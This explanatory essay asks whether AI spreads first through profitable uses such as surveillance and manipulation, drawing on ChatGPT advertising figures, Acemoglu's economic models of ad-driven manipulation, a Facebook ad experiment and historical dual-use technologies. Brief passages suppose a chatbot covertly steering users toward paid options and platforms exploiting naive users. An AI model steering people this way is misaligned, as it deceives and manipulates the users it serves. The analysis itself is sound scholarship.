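# Does advanced AI spread first through its most profitable uses, such as surveillance and manipulation?

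## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a general-purpose technology. One model can write software, tutor a child, summarize a police file or sell a holiday. Who pays for these uses partly determines which spread first and how widely. Some people expect the most profitable uses to spread first, and they expect those to be surveillance, manipulation and warfare.

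On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements to American users of the free and low-cost versions of ChatGPT, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By early December, advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year, a figure that EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) attributes to the company's finance chief. OpenAI's total revenue was about $50 billion a year, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. So roughly 94 percent of the revenue came from other sources, chiefly subscriptions and sales to businesses.

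Whether people notice the advertisements or the 94 percent will depend on whether they hold the expectation or doubt it. Noticing either one doesn't test the expectation, because it combines three claims that need different evidence.

### Three claims

The selection claim is that profit decides which uses of AI spread. On this view, firms build and sell whatever makes the most money, and a use that makes little money stays small however much good it would do. The content claim is that surveillance and manipulation are the most profitable uses. The drift claim is that systems move toward surveillance, manipulation or military use after firms or governments introduce them for other purposes.

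Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. If AI spreads first to its most profitable uses, and those are programming and bookkeeping, the selection claim holds but the content claim fails. If surveillance pays best but laws or scruples hold sellers back, the content claim holds but the selection claim fails. Drift doesn't require profit. A city that already owns a camera network may turn it to a new purpose after a riot because doing so is cheap and politically convenient. The popular expectation requires both selection and content, but people often defend it with cases of drift, which establish neither.

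The content claim predates chatbots. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, cites the security writer Bruce Schneier, who called surveillance the business model of the internet, and Shoshana Zuboff, who calls this arrangement "surveillance capitalism". In Müller's account, people get free services in exchange for the data they leave behind. More attention yields more data, so the services try to gain, hold and direct attention. The data then makes it easier to influence the same people, mostly to get their money. Müller was describing social media, games and online shops, and the account may or may not apply to AI that customers pay for directly.

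The question also comes up in discussions of catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity. People there worry about who will hold the most capable systems, and what those holders will have practised doing with weaker ones. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, list persuasion by AI among the mechanisms that could concentrate power, and add that holding such power leaves platform owners exposed to autocratic governments. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, observes that AI-enabled military targeting can sharply shorten the time between collecting data and acting on it, often with little human oversight. If the most profitable early uses are of these kinds, people who worry about catastrophe have a reason to care about ordinary commercial uses of AI.

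### Definitions, and where they are in dispute

A technology is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes, or both civilian and military ones. Longo's example is the drone swarm, a group of small aircraft that coordinate by following simple local rules. Rescue services want swarms for finding survivors and sorting casualties by urgency, while armed forces want them for reconnaissance and possibly for coordinating strikes. The two distinctions don't always match, since a stalking app is civilian but harmful. Nearly everything, including a kitchen knife, can be used for both good and harm, so knowing that AI is dual-use doesn't help predict which of its uses will spread first.

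Dual-use drift occurs when a deployed technology moves over time from its original purpose toward surveillance, manipulation or military use. For example, it would be drift if fire brigades adopted swarms to find survivors and police forces later used the same technology to follow demonstrators. The swarms in Longo's study are not an example, because the Dutch project developing them was meant from the start to serve both soldiers and first responders.

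Function creep is a narrower term than drift. It means using one system or dataset for purposes beyond those announced when it was introduced. Longo notes that some drone swarm controls estimate the human operator's mental load from signals such as brain-wave readings, so that the software can take over tasks when the load is high. If an employer later used those readings to decide on promotions, that would be function creep, even if drone swarms in general had not drifted. Drift can also happen without function creep, when each new buyer states its purpose openly.

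Surveillance is collecting or analysing data about identifiable people in order to influence, manage or control them, as when a police force runs face recognition on street cameras to build profiles of passers-by. Müller frames the subject more widely, around access to private and personally identifiable data, so any count of surveillance uses depends on which definition is chosen. A hospital's patient records fall under Müller's framing as soon as the hospital creates them, but they meet the narrower definition only when someone uses them for a purpose such as deciding whom to refuse insurance.

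Manipulation here means influencing a person's choice, for the influencer's benefit, by hiding the influence or exploiting a weakness in judgement. Müller points to "dark patterns", designs of web pages and games that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. One example is a subscription that takes one click to start and a long phone call to cancel. Müller's test is whether the influence undermines autonomous rational choice, regardless of who benefits. A hidden nudge that helps only the person nudged could therefore count as manipulation under Müller's test but not under the definition used here.

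The hardest case is targeted advertising, which is chosen for a person using data about that person or their current activity. OpenAI's position implies that such advertising need not be manipulation. The company labels each advertisement as sponsored, separates it from the answer and promises that it does not affect the answer. This is sponsored placement, which means showing a paid item prominently without changing what the system says about it. Müller is more suspicious, arguing that with enough data about a person, an algorithm can select just the input likely to influence that person, and that many advertisers will exploit biases by any legal means.

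OpenAI's safeguards address only half of the definition of manipulation, because labelling an advertisement stops it from being hidden but not from exploiting someone. A clearly labelled advertisement for a high-interest loan would still be manipulation if it were aimed at someone who had just described being desperate for cash, whereas one for a meal kit, aimed at someone planning a shared dinner, would not. It therefore makes sense to judge manipulation case by case, and to count targeted advertising as surveillance whenever it draws on stored data about the person. ChatGPT's advertising meets that test for surveillance because OpenAI matches advertisements to a user's past chats as well as to the current topic, although advertisers receive only totals of views and clicks. An advertisement chosen solely from the words a person has just typed is a borderline case.

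Undisclosed active steering, in which a system argues in its own words for the option someone has paid to promote, would be a far clearer case of manipulation.

### Who pays, and for what

Four kinds of buyer pay for AI: individual users, advertisers, employers and states.

Individual users want help with their own aims. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists as typical examples choosing software, learning a language, planning a renovation and looking for a job. Some users also pay OpenAI to avoid advertisements, which ChatGPT's more expensive subscriptions don't carry. People on the free version can turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

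Advertisers want to reach people who are about to make a choice. Search engines and social networks have to infer much of what their users want, but chatbot users often state it outright. For this reason, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) suggests that chatbot advertising could be unusually lucrative.

Employers mostly want work done. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has focused on companies and on programming, and gets about 80 percent of its business from companies, according to EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*. An employer may also want to monitor its workers, and can buy AI for that too.

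States want AI for both office work and coercion, and sometimes get both from the same supplier. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has offered Californian state and local agencies its business version of ChatGPT at a discount. The swarm project in Longo's study, which the Dutch Research Council partly funds, serves the needs of both an air force and a fire service. A state's purchase of AI is therefore weak evidence of what it wants the AI for.

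An individual who pays for an AI system is usually also the person it affects, whereas advertisers, employers and police forces pay for systems that affect other people. If those people dislike the system, the seller loses money only if they can leave, which is easier for a shopper than for an employee or a citizen. This is the best reason to take the content claim seriously before looking at any figures.

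### What would support each claim, and what would count against it

Testing the selection claim requires estimating how profitable different uses are before they spread, then checking whether the more profitable ones spread sooner than others that were just as feasible. The claim would be weakened if firms gave up a profitable use for years at real cost, or if uses that lost money spread just as widely as profitable ones.

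Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of advertising, which Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes, is a weak counterexample to the selection claim. A company that sells mainly to businesses loses little by refusing ads, and Anthropic publicized its refusal with a commercial during the Super Bowl, American television's most expensive advertising slot. Müller noted in 2020 that some companies treat better privacy as a selling point. Profit can explain Anthropic's refusal about as well as it would have explained a decision to run ads. This flexibility is the selection claim's main weakness, because a claim that fits every outcome after the fact has no content, and only estimates of profit made in advance can fix that.

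Testing the content claim requires comparing profits across uses. The claim gains support if surveillance and manipulation return more per dollar spent than programming or office work, or if they take a growing share of the industry's profit. It loses support if they remain a small, unexceptional business while other uses grow. Revenue is a poor substitute for profit. OpenAI is privately held and does not publish its full results. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, according to reports that Forlini cites. Outsiders can't tell from such figures which of its products make money.

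Axios reports that OpenAI has given investors a testable forecast of its advertising revenue: $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027 and $100 billion in 2030, when it assumes 2.75 billion weekly users, or about $36 per user per year. The 2026 forecast is already hard to score because it could mean revenue over the whole year or the annual pace at the year's end. Suppose the business ran at a $1 billion annual pace from January to August, $2 billion from September to November and $3 billion in December, which is generous given when it reached those levels. It would then have taken in about $1.4 billion over the year, well short of the forecast. If OpenAI meant the pace at the year's end, it has beaten the forecast. Revenue of $100 billion in 2030 would support the content claim only if advertising had also outgrown the company's other lines of business, and only to the extent that the advertising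 was surveillance or manipulation.

To test the drift claim, researchers would pick a group of systems when they are introduced, record their stated purposes and track how their uses change. The evidence would support the claim if more systems moved toward surveillance, manipulation or military use than away from it. It would count against the claim if most systems kept their original uses, or if equal numbers moved in each direction. Equal movement is plausible because Longo describes data and algorithms as migrating *between* civil and military uses.

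ChatGPT, which launched in 2022, is one case of movement, because it added advertising in 2026. OpenAI now uses people's past chats, which they wrote to get answers, to help select the ads it shows them. Whether that is function creep depends on what the company had announced when it collected the chats. OpenAI has promised that answers will always be independent of advertising. If it moved from showing labelled ads to steering users through the answers, it would break that promise, and that would be much stronger evidence of drift than the ads alone.

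### The denominator problem

Much of the writing on AI and surveillance lists examples, such as a camera system in one city, a scoring tool in another, or a chatbot that flatters its users into staying. Even if every example is accurate, a list can't establish what share of AI use is surveillance, because that also requires an estimate of total AI use. Fifty examples are compatible with a share of 90% or 0.1%. Selective attention makes the problem worse, because reporters and scholars look for surveillance and seldom write about payroll software.

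ChatGPT's advertising business looks more important when measured by its growth than by its share of OpenAI's total. Its annual pace tripled between the end of August and the start of December, to $3 billion, which is 6 percent of OpenAI's $50 billion. The $2 billion pace from before the holiday season is 4 percent of the same total. EconoTimes cautions against comparing the $3 billion with OpenAI's projected revenue of $35 billion for the whole of 2026. The result, almost 9 percent, would be meaningless because it compares a recent pace with a full year's total.

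Even the 6 percent figure is uncertain, because annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, and the recent period can be a quarter, a month or a single day. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. The advertising figure followed Cyber Monday, one of the busiest days of the year for online shopping.

Counting people instead of dollars gives a very different answer. *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, cites OpenAI's finance chief as saying that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and just over 100 million subscribers. On those numbers, about eleven in twelve users pay nothing, and the free version is where most advertisements can appear. Not all of these users see advertisements, because OpenAI excludes users it believes are under 18, users who opt out and countries where it has yet to introduce them. Still, advertising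 could bring in a twentieth of the company's revenue while reaching a majority of its users. The content claim is about money, so it should be measured as a share of profit or, failing that, revenue. For concerns about AI's effect on the public, the number of people reached is a better measure.

The drift claim depends on the share of all introduced systems that drifted, and that total includes the thousands that kept doing the routine work they were bought for. Ten systems that turned to surveillance would be alarming if only twelve had been introduced, but unremarkable if there had been ten thousand.

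## Economic models of which uses firms pursue

The economic theory of directed technological change supports the selection claim. It explains which kinds of technology people invent and improve by the profits they expect from each. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) sets out a compact version of the theory and asks whether market incentives lead to good choices of technology. One of his examples is the early twentieth-century work of the chemists Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch, which led to synthetic fertilizer that greatly raised crop yields, and also to more powerful explosives that killed millions of people.

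### How expected profit steers invention

Suppose an economy has two technologies that partly substitute for each other, as clean and dirty energy do. A fixed number of scientists can work on either one. A scientist who invents a new machine owns it and profits from its sales, so each scientist works on whichever technology promises more profit.

New machines for technology 1 appear at the rate

Ṅ₁ = η₁ × N₁^((1+δ)/2) × N₂^((1−δ)/2) × S₁

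and the equation for technology 2 is the same with the numbers swapped. N₁ and N₂ count the kinds of machine that already exist for each technology, so they measure how advanced it is. Ṅ₁ is the number of kinds added per unit of time, S₁ is the number of scientists working on technology 1, and η₁ is their productivity. The symbol δ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the degree of path dependence. When δ is zero, past inventions in both technologies help a scientist equally. As δ rises, earlier work on the same technology helps more and work on the other helps less, so whichever technology is ahead becomes easier to improve.

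Scientists will work on both technologies only if both pay equally well, which requires

η₁ × N₁^δ × π₁ = η₂ × N₂^δ × π₂

Here π is the profit from one kind of machine. It equals μ × ψ × x, where ψ is the cost of making one more machine, μ is the markup as a fraction of that cost, and x is the number sold. If the left side is larger, every scientist moves to technology 1.

The more profitable technology doesn't necessarily take over. As a technology advances, its product becomes plentiful and cheap, which lowers the profit from improving it further. Path dependence has the opposite effect, favoring research in the technology that is already ahead. Acemoglu shows that the economy settles into a stable mix of two technologies if δ, the strength of path dependence, is smaller than 1/σ, where σ measures how easily the economy can substitute the labor used with one technology for the labor used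 with the other. If δ is larger than 1/σ, research ends up in a single technology from almost any starting point. In his main estimates, δ is never above about 0.24, and the condition for a stable mix always holds. So even where scientists care only about profit, less profitable uses can keep attracting research.

There is good evidence that profit directs invention. Acemoglu reviews his study of the drug industry with Joshua Linn, in which a 1 percent larger market went with 4 percent more new non-generic drugs. He also describes Walker Hanlon's work on the American Civil War, when a naval blockade cut British mills off from American cotton. British inventors responded with a burst of patents for spinning other varieties, mainly Indian, while weaving patents did not jump. Evidence on how markups affect invention is much thinner. Acemoglu knows of only one relevant study, which found that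 the fixed length of patents pushes companies toward treatments for late-stage cancer and away from prevention.

### Where profit and social value part

Acemoglu then compares the market's choice with the best choice for society, on the assumption that a planner can reassign scientists but can't change prices. Slightly rearranged, his result is

nSP / nEQ = [ (m₁ / m₂) × (1 − τ₂) / (1 − τ₁) ]^(σ / (1 − δσ))

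nEQ is the ratio N₂/N₁ that the market reaches, and nSP is the ratio that would be best for society. Profit makes up a share m of a machine's price, where m = μ/(1 + μ). The externality, τ, is the harm a technology does to people outside the sale, as a fraction of the extra output it brings. A result of 1 means the market ratio is the best one for society, and a result below 1 means the market has too much of technology 2.

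Markups distort the choice because the inventor counts only the seller's share of the gain from an invention, while society counts the buyer's share equally. High markups also keep people from using a good technology, which is a reason to want more of it, but this effect is weaker in the model. Externalities distort the choice because they aren't part of anyone's profit. The exponent magnifies both distortions when the two technologies are close substitutes or path dependence is strong.

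Acemoglu estimates the size of the effect in health care. His estimated markup is 1.70 for companies that make cures and 0.46 for those that work on prevention, so profit makes up 63 percent of the price of a cure and 32 percent of the price of prevention. With his estimates of σ and δ, the best ratio of curative to preventive technology is about 0.43 times the actual ratio. He puts the loss at 5 or 6 percent of health care consumption.

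For automation, he assumes equal markups and a harm of 7 percent, which represents what workers lose when they are forced out of well-paid jobs. The best ratio of automation to other technology is then 0.82 times the actual ratio, and the loss is about 1 percent of consumption. In energy, the best ratio of dirty to clean technology is about half the actual ratio if he counts only damage within the United States, and close to zero if he counts damage worldwide. He calls all these figures suggestive and urges caution.

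He estimates only automation, health care and energy, not surveillance or manipulation. He suggests that AI researchers may have followed one another's visions too far toward automation and mass data collection, but leaves that for others to investigate. Applying his formula to surveillance would require its profit margin relative to other uses of AI and a monetary value for the harm it does. In some cases that value could be negative, meaning a net benefit, for example if a shop's cameras also deter crime against its neighbours. Without these numbers, the theory is compatible with either too much surveillance or too little.

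### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a firm can build either a tutoring service or a tool for targeting advertisements, but not both, and the two cost the same to develop.

| Use | Worth to buyers | Firm captures | Buyers keep | Harm to users | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| Targeting | 60 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 30 |

The firm builds the targeting tool because it captures 40 from targeting and only 20 from tutoring. Society would do better with tutoring, which is worth 100 in total, while targeting is worth 30 (60 minus the users' loss of 30). The firm would choose tutoring if it could capture more than 40 of the 100, and students could still keep nearly 60. It would also choose tutoring if the targeting tool were taxed by more than 20, or if it had to compensate users for their loss.

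The firm chooses targeting over tutoring because it captures two thirds of the value of targeting and only a fifth of the value of tutoring. It would make the same choice if targeting did users no harm, even though tutoring would still be worth more, by 100 to 60. If it captured 40 percent of each, tutoring would earn it 40 and targeting 24.

Such a gap is plausible. Advertisers bidding against each other in an auction give up much of what an ad is worth to them, while a tutoring service that charges everyone the same price must keep it low enough for most families to afford. But employers pay well for software that saves them wages, and ads are still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. The example proves only that a firm can have reason to pick the worse use. Whether AI firms have such a reason depends on the real numbers, which are the subject of the content claim.

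### When better data helps users, and when it harms them

The example also assumes that targeting harms users, which is disputed. Many economists expect platforms with more data to match people with products that suit them better. Zuboff, the critic of surveillance capitalism, takes the opposite view. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, work out when users gain and when they lose.

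The central idea in their model is what they call glossiness. A glossy product seems better than it is, at least temporarily, because of its packaging, its advertising or drawbacks that appear late. A platform offers a user one product at a time and sets the price. Each product is either good, and worth 1 to the user, or bad, and worth 0. The user can't tell which at first but learns by using it. A good product never gives trouble. A bad product without gloss eventually does, and the user then stops using it. A bad product with gloss gives no trouble until the gloss wears off, which happens at a rate ρ, so gloss lasts 1/ρ on average.

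While nothing goes wrong, the user grows more confident in the product and the platform raises the price to match. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 products are good and that 10 of the 50 bad ones never show their flaws. After long use without trouble, a user can be sure that a product is one of the 50 good ones or one of these 10, and will put the chance that it is good at 50/60, or 83 percent. The price will have risen from 0.50 to about 0.83, even if the product is one of the 10 bad ones and worth nothing.

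A platform without much data knows no more than the user does, so it offers the product the user thinks is best and switches to another if that one disappoints. AI lets the platform predict, from the behavior of similar people, which products will be glossy for this user. Only bad products are glossy, so the platform can now identify some of the bad ones with certainty. If gloss wears off quickly, a glossy product won't sell for long, so the platform steers the user away from it, which leaves the user better off than before. If gloss lasts, the platform may offer the glossy product even ahead of others the user rates more highly, because its price will keep rising, and this leaves both the user and society as a whole worse off.

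The platform's profit rises in both cases, so firms' heavy spending on user data doesn't show whether they mean to help users or manipulate them. Which one is more profitable depends on how long a product's flaws can stay hidden. On this reasoning, a platform has less to gain from pushing shoes that fall apart in a month than from pushing a credit card whose costs arrive later. When gloss is long-lasting and users start out with little idea of which products are good, a larger catalogue makes matters worse because it gives the platform more glossy products to choose from.

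The result depends on the assumption that users reason correctly from their own experience but never ask why the platform is offering them this product. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, points out that fully rational users could treat any unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation. The platform could not then use its extra knowledge at all, either to manipulate users or to help them.

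### Naive and sophisticated users

The glossiness model has a single platform and no choice of business model. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) adds competition and a choice between advertising and subscription. In this model, a platform offers entertainment, and a separate firm sells a product that suits some users and not others. Ads are informative because they appeal more often to users the product suits, but they also appeal to some users it doesn't suit. Sophisticated users know how often this happens, while naive users underestimate it, partly because they don't realize how closely advertisers tailor ads to them.

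The paper illustrates the mechanism with a product that suits half of all users and an ad that appeals to 70 percent of those users and 30 percent of the rest. Sophisticated users who like the ad put the chance that the product suits them at 70 percent, and those who dislike it put it at 30 percent. Half of all users like the ad, so the average estimate is 50 percent, the same as before anyone saw it. Naive users believe that the ad never appeals to anyone the product doesn't suit, so those who like it are certain that the product suits them, and those who dislike it put the chance at about 23 percent. Their average estimate rises from 50 to about 62 percent.

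Demand in the model rises linearly with this belief. Ads therefore leave total sales to sophisticated users unchanged and increase total sales to naive ones, so the firm will pay only to reach naive users. The platform compares this advertising income with what it could earn by charging everyone a subscription. It chooses advertising if the ads mislead naive users enough, and the more naive users there are, the less misleading the ads have to be.

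In this model, a platform that can offer two plans sells sophisticated users a subscription without ads and gives naive users a free plan with as many ads as they will tolerate. Both groups end up worse off than if the platform did not exist. Naive users buy too much of a product that may not suit them, and their demand lets the firm selling it raise the price, which sophisticated users also pay. An ideal planner would still show sophisticated users some ads, because ads help people choose.

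ChatGPT's free and paid plans look much like this arrangement. However, Acemoglu and colleagues had social media, streaming and mobile games in mind, and they consider the model less suited to search, where people mainly want an answer. Chatbots offer a choice of plans, as streaming services do, but people often use them like search engines.

Competition helps less than one might expect. Ads keep two sellers of identical products from undercutting each other until the price falls to cost. Users who have seen different ads and reacted to them differently no longer see the products as identical, so each seller can charge more to the people who liked its ad. Competition between platforms drives subscription fees to zero. If ads have little power to sway buyers, the platforms drop them as well. Otherwise, both platforms make their money from advertising. They show naive users fewer ads than a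 monopolist would, but still too many, because naive users think the ads are useful and have little reason to leave for a rival that shows fewer. In an extension where platforms also decide how misleading to make their ads, they choose the most misleading kind available, whether or not they face competition.

The model depends on naive users erring toward optimism. The mechanism would fail if ads made them too pessimistic, although firms would then have no reason to buy the ads. The assumption of linear demand matters less. If demand had another shape, platforms might also earn something from advertising to sophisticated users, but naive users would still bring in extra money. The model can't measure how many people are naive, or how naive they are. Experiments on whether chatbots can steer buyers provide more direct evidence on that question.

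### Markets, planners and reputation

Acemoglu accepts the objection that governments may choose technologies even less wisely than markets do, and notes that attempts to pick winning technologies have often failed. One study he cites found that traditional American defense research contracts became less effective over time, while more open-ended funding produced more successful innovations. Another found that recent Chinese industrial policy did not make firms more productive. But he argues that correcting a measured distortion takes less knowledge than picking a winner. A government that taxes carbon, for example, needs an estimate of the harm per ton but can leave the engineering to firms. Similarly, the paper on business models shows that a high enough flat tax on advertising revenue would raise welfare by pushing platforms toward subscriptions.

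This answer works better for carbon than for surveillance. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but the harm from a record of someone's movements depends on who holds it and how they use it. Governments also buy surveillance, so the officials who are supposed to correct the market may be among its customers. Acemoglu recognizes that corruption and special interests could undermine attempts to redirect research, but leaves that problem for future work.

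Reputation might restrain firms even without a planner, since a seller who hopes for repeat business has a reason not to cheat. The glossiness model partly captures this, because its platform avoids products whose gloss will soon wear off and end their sales. The restraint weakens the longer a flaw takes to surface. It also protects users only from the product, not from the platform, because a disappointed user in the model accepts the platform's next offer. Real customers can leave the platform and warn their friends, so the model probably understates the effect of reputation.

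In their paper on business models, Acemoglu and colleagues let naive users learn. Someone who likes an ad, buys the product and is disappointed becomes permanently sophisticated. Showing more ads therefore reduces the number of naive users faster, which makes subscriptions more attractive to the platform. The main results still hold if new users replace old ones quickly, and they cite figures suggesting that typically only 5 to 8 percent of people still use an app a month after installing it. These figures are weak support because people who abandon one app don't forget what they have learned about ads when they install the next, so rapid turnover needn't bring in new naive users.

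### What advertising costs Facebook users

The best direct measurement of harm from targeted advertising comes from Facebook. Since 2013 the company has kept ads out of the newsfeed, its main stream of posts, for a random 0.5 percent of its users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used this nine-year experiment to measure how much the ads bother people. In spring 2022 they offered users in 13 countries a random sum between $5 and $100 to deactivate their accounts for a month. A few of those who accepted were actually paid to deactivate, so respondents had a reason to answer honestly. If ads are a burden, people who don't see them should want more money to give up Facebook.

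Users without ads wanted a median of $31.95, only 91 cents more than the $31.04 wanted by users with ads. The difference is not statistically significant, and with 53,083 people in the sample, the researchers would probably have detected a true difference of $3.18 or more. The ads therefore probably reduce Facebook's value to the typical user by less than a tenth. Either people don't mind the ads much, or finding useful products makes up for the annoyance.

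Four of the seven authors work for Meta, which owns Facebook. A fifth used to, and the other two have received unrestricted gifts from the company. Only 2 to 3 percent of the people who saw the invitation completed the survey. The sum people demand to give up Facebook is also an imperfect measure of how much it benefits them. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues found in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* that deactivating Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections improved people's well-being and lowered the value they put on it afterwards. This suggests that the sums in the advertising experiment overstate Facebook's benefit in both groups, though the gap between the groups may still be accurate.

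Acemoglu and colleagues reply, in the business-model paper, that the main social costs of advertising may come from its effects on the whole market. In their model, sophisticated users lose because ads shown to other people raise the product's price, which even a Facebook user who sees no ads has to pay. Naive users lose by buying things that don't suit them, but because they believe the ads are helpful, the loss wouldn't be reflected in the value they put on Facebook. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that their result covers only what happens when one user stops seeing ads and everyone else continues.

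The reply is logically sound, but it means the experiment can't support the model either. A better test would be whether prices fall when advertising becomes less effective, as the model predicts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Deisenroth and others, which found that product prices instead rose and markets became more concentrated after digital advertising in the United States lost some of its effectiveness. Deisenroth is one of the Meta employees behind the Facebook experiment, so the finding is not independent of it. A possible explanation is that cheap, well-aimed ads help small firms take customers from large ones, as other research suggests they did for American craft brewers. The model leaves out this benefit because it assumes a fixed number of sellers.

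## Historical cases: technologies first used for war or state control

The expectation that AI will spread through war and state control is based more on history than on economic models. The United States dropped nuclear bombs on Japan twelve years before it opened its first full-scale nuclear power station, and armies navigated by satellite before drivers did. The table lists these cases and four others, roughly in order of date.

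| Technology | Who paid first | First large use | Main use since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punched-card tabulators | American health and census offices, late 1880s | Counting the 1890 US census | Business accounts, until computers took over |
| Fingerprinting | British colonial government of Bengal, 1870s | Police records, in India from 1897 and London from 1901 | Police and identity records; since the 2010s also unlocking phones |
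| Haber–Bosch process | The chemical company BASF, 1908 | Fertilizer from 1913, explosives from 1915 | Fertilizer |
| Nuclear fission | US government, from 1940 | Atomic bombs, 1945 | Electricity, from the 1950s |
| Numerically controlled machine tools | US Air Force, 1949 | Aircraft parts, 1950s | Manufacturing of all kinds |
| Satellite navigation (GPS) | US Department of Defense, 1973 | Military navigation, notably in the 1991 Gulf War | Civilian navigation and timing |

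Militaries funded the early development of fission, machine tools and GPS, which were later used mostly for civilian purposes. The Haber–Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, was used first for farming, then for war, then for farming again. Governments were the first customers for tabulators, which they used to count people, and for fingerprinting, which they used to identify them.

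### From the military to everyone else

GPS grew out of several navigation systems that the Defense Department had developed or ordered, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995). The first satellite was launched in 1978. The design included an unencrypted signal from early on, and surveyors were buying receivers by 1982, although popular accounts often date civilian GPS to a promise made in 1983. That year, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, the Reagan administration promised civilian aircraft free use of the system. Weeden (2025) traces wider civilian and commercial use to three separate decisions, two of them largely unknown, and argues that people misremember the third.

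The Los Angeles Times' *Military Satellite System Vital to U.S. Economy, Study Says* describes a study by the research organization RAND, which found that civilian uses of GPS already overshadowed military ones by 1996. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War* reported that the commercial market had grown faster than anyone predicted, which complicated the military's decisions about who should control the signal. In 2019 RTI International, a nonprofit research institute, estimated that GPS had brought ten American industries $1.4 trillion in benefits since 1983, about 90 percent of it after 2010. Even knowing exactly who used GPS in 1985 would have given little idea of how it would later be used.

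Two of RTI's ten industries are location-based services and telematics, which includes the remote tracking of vehicles. A delivery company that tracks its drivers' routes to discipline them is using GPS for surveillance, unlike a phone map that keeps no record of where its user has been. So GPS moved from military use to civilian convenience, and some of those civilian uses then turned into surveillance. The $1.4 trillion figure doesn't show how much of the civilian use is surveillance.

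Fission followed a similar path at far greater cost. The American bomb project cost about $2 billion at the time. Within about a year of the bombing of Hiroshima, a reactor built for the project was supplying radioactive isotopes for cancer research. The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened in 1957 at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Its reactor came out of the navy's program and used a design the navy had favored for its own reasons.

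Neither case gives much support to the selection claim, that profit decides which uses spread. No company could have made money from a satellite network in 1973 or a chain reaction in 1942, and the government paid for both because it wanted them for war. Its contractors made profits, but those profits resulted from the government's choice.

### Fertilizer, census returns and fingerprints

Acemoglu gives the example of Haber and Bosch, whose chemistry led to both fertilizer and explosives, but doesn't mention that fertilizer came first. BASF supported Haber's work because farmers depended on nitrate from Chile and wanted another source of nitrogen. Its first ammonia plant, at Oppau, began production for fertilizer in September 1913. When war and a British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate, the company added equipment to turn ammonia into nitric acid for explosives, and by 1915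 it was supplying the army. A much larger plant with state backing opened at Leuna in 1917. After the war, both plants mainly made fertilizer, which today uses most of the world's ammonia.

This civilian technology did turn to war, but only because of a world war, and the change didn't last. Which large use came first depends on what "large" means. Fertilizer came first if it means one factory's output, but explosives probably did if it means supplying a whole country.

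Today's chatbots resemble Haber–Bosch more than GPS in that private investors paid for most of their development and the public had them early. However, American defense money supported much of the older research behind them, and armed forces now buy them too.

Herman Hollerith, an engineer who had worked on the 1880 US census, built his tabulators to count information that clerks had punched into cards. The 1890 census gathered data about identifiable people but used it to produce totals, which doesn't meet the definition of surveillance. Railways and insurers soon became important customers. In 1933 the new Nazi government held a census that IBM's German subsidiary tabulated, and the 1939 census asked about Jewish grandparents. Historians disagree about how much the machines, as opposed to paper registers, helped the persecutors find people.

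The American case is better documented. In 1942 officials used tabulations from the 1940 census to plan the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. This was function creep, since people had answered the census for another purpose. The German census of 1939 was not function creep, because officials wanted the racial data from the start. No one in either country needed a profit motive, and the tabulators' ordinary business in payrolls and insurance continued throughout.

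Of the six cases, only fingerprinting began as a means of controlling individuals and mostly remained one. William Herschel, a British magistrate in Bengal, introduced it in 1877 for pensions, property deeds and jail records, to stop people from impersonating each other or denying their signatures. Police forces adopted it after officials in Bengal worked out how to classify prints so that a clerk could search thousands of them. Phone sensors came later and give the owner control instead, usually keeping the print on the device and shutting other people out.

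### Noble's argument about machine tools

The historian David Noble argued that a wish to control people can shape even a technology that isn't used to watch them. His *Social Choice in Machine Design* compares two ways of automating machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which skilled machinists had guided by hand to cut metal parts. With record-playback, which General Electric developed in 1946 and 1947, a machinist made a part once while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. With numerical control, a programmer converts a mathematical description of the part into cutting commands. The Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on numerical control from 1949 to 1959. The military spent $62 million on development alone, but the machines still performed poorly and cost too much for small firms.

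Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) argues that numerical control prevailed over equally promising methods because those methods left skilled workers in control of production. Numerical control let managers move the planning of a cut from the shop floor to an office.

A plainer explanation is that aircraft builders wanted large, intricate parts with precise dimensions, and a recording can only repeat what a machinist has already managed to cut. An EBSCO reference article on the competing methods gives both reasons: numerical control could automate general-purpose tools, and it gave managers more control.

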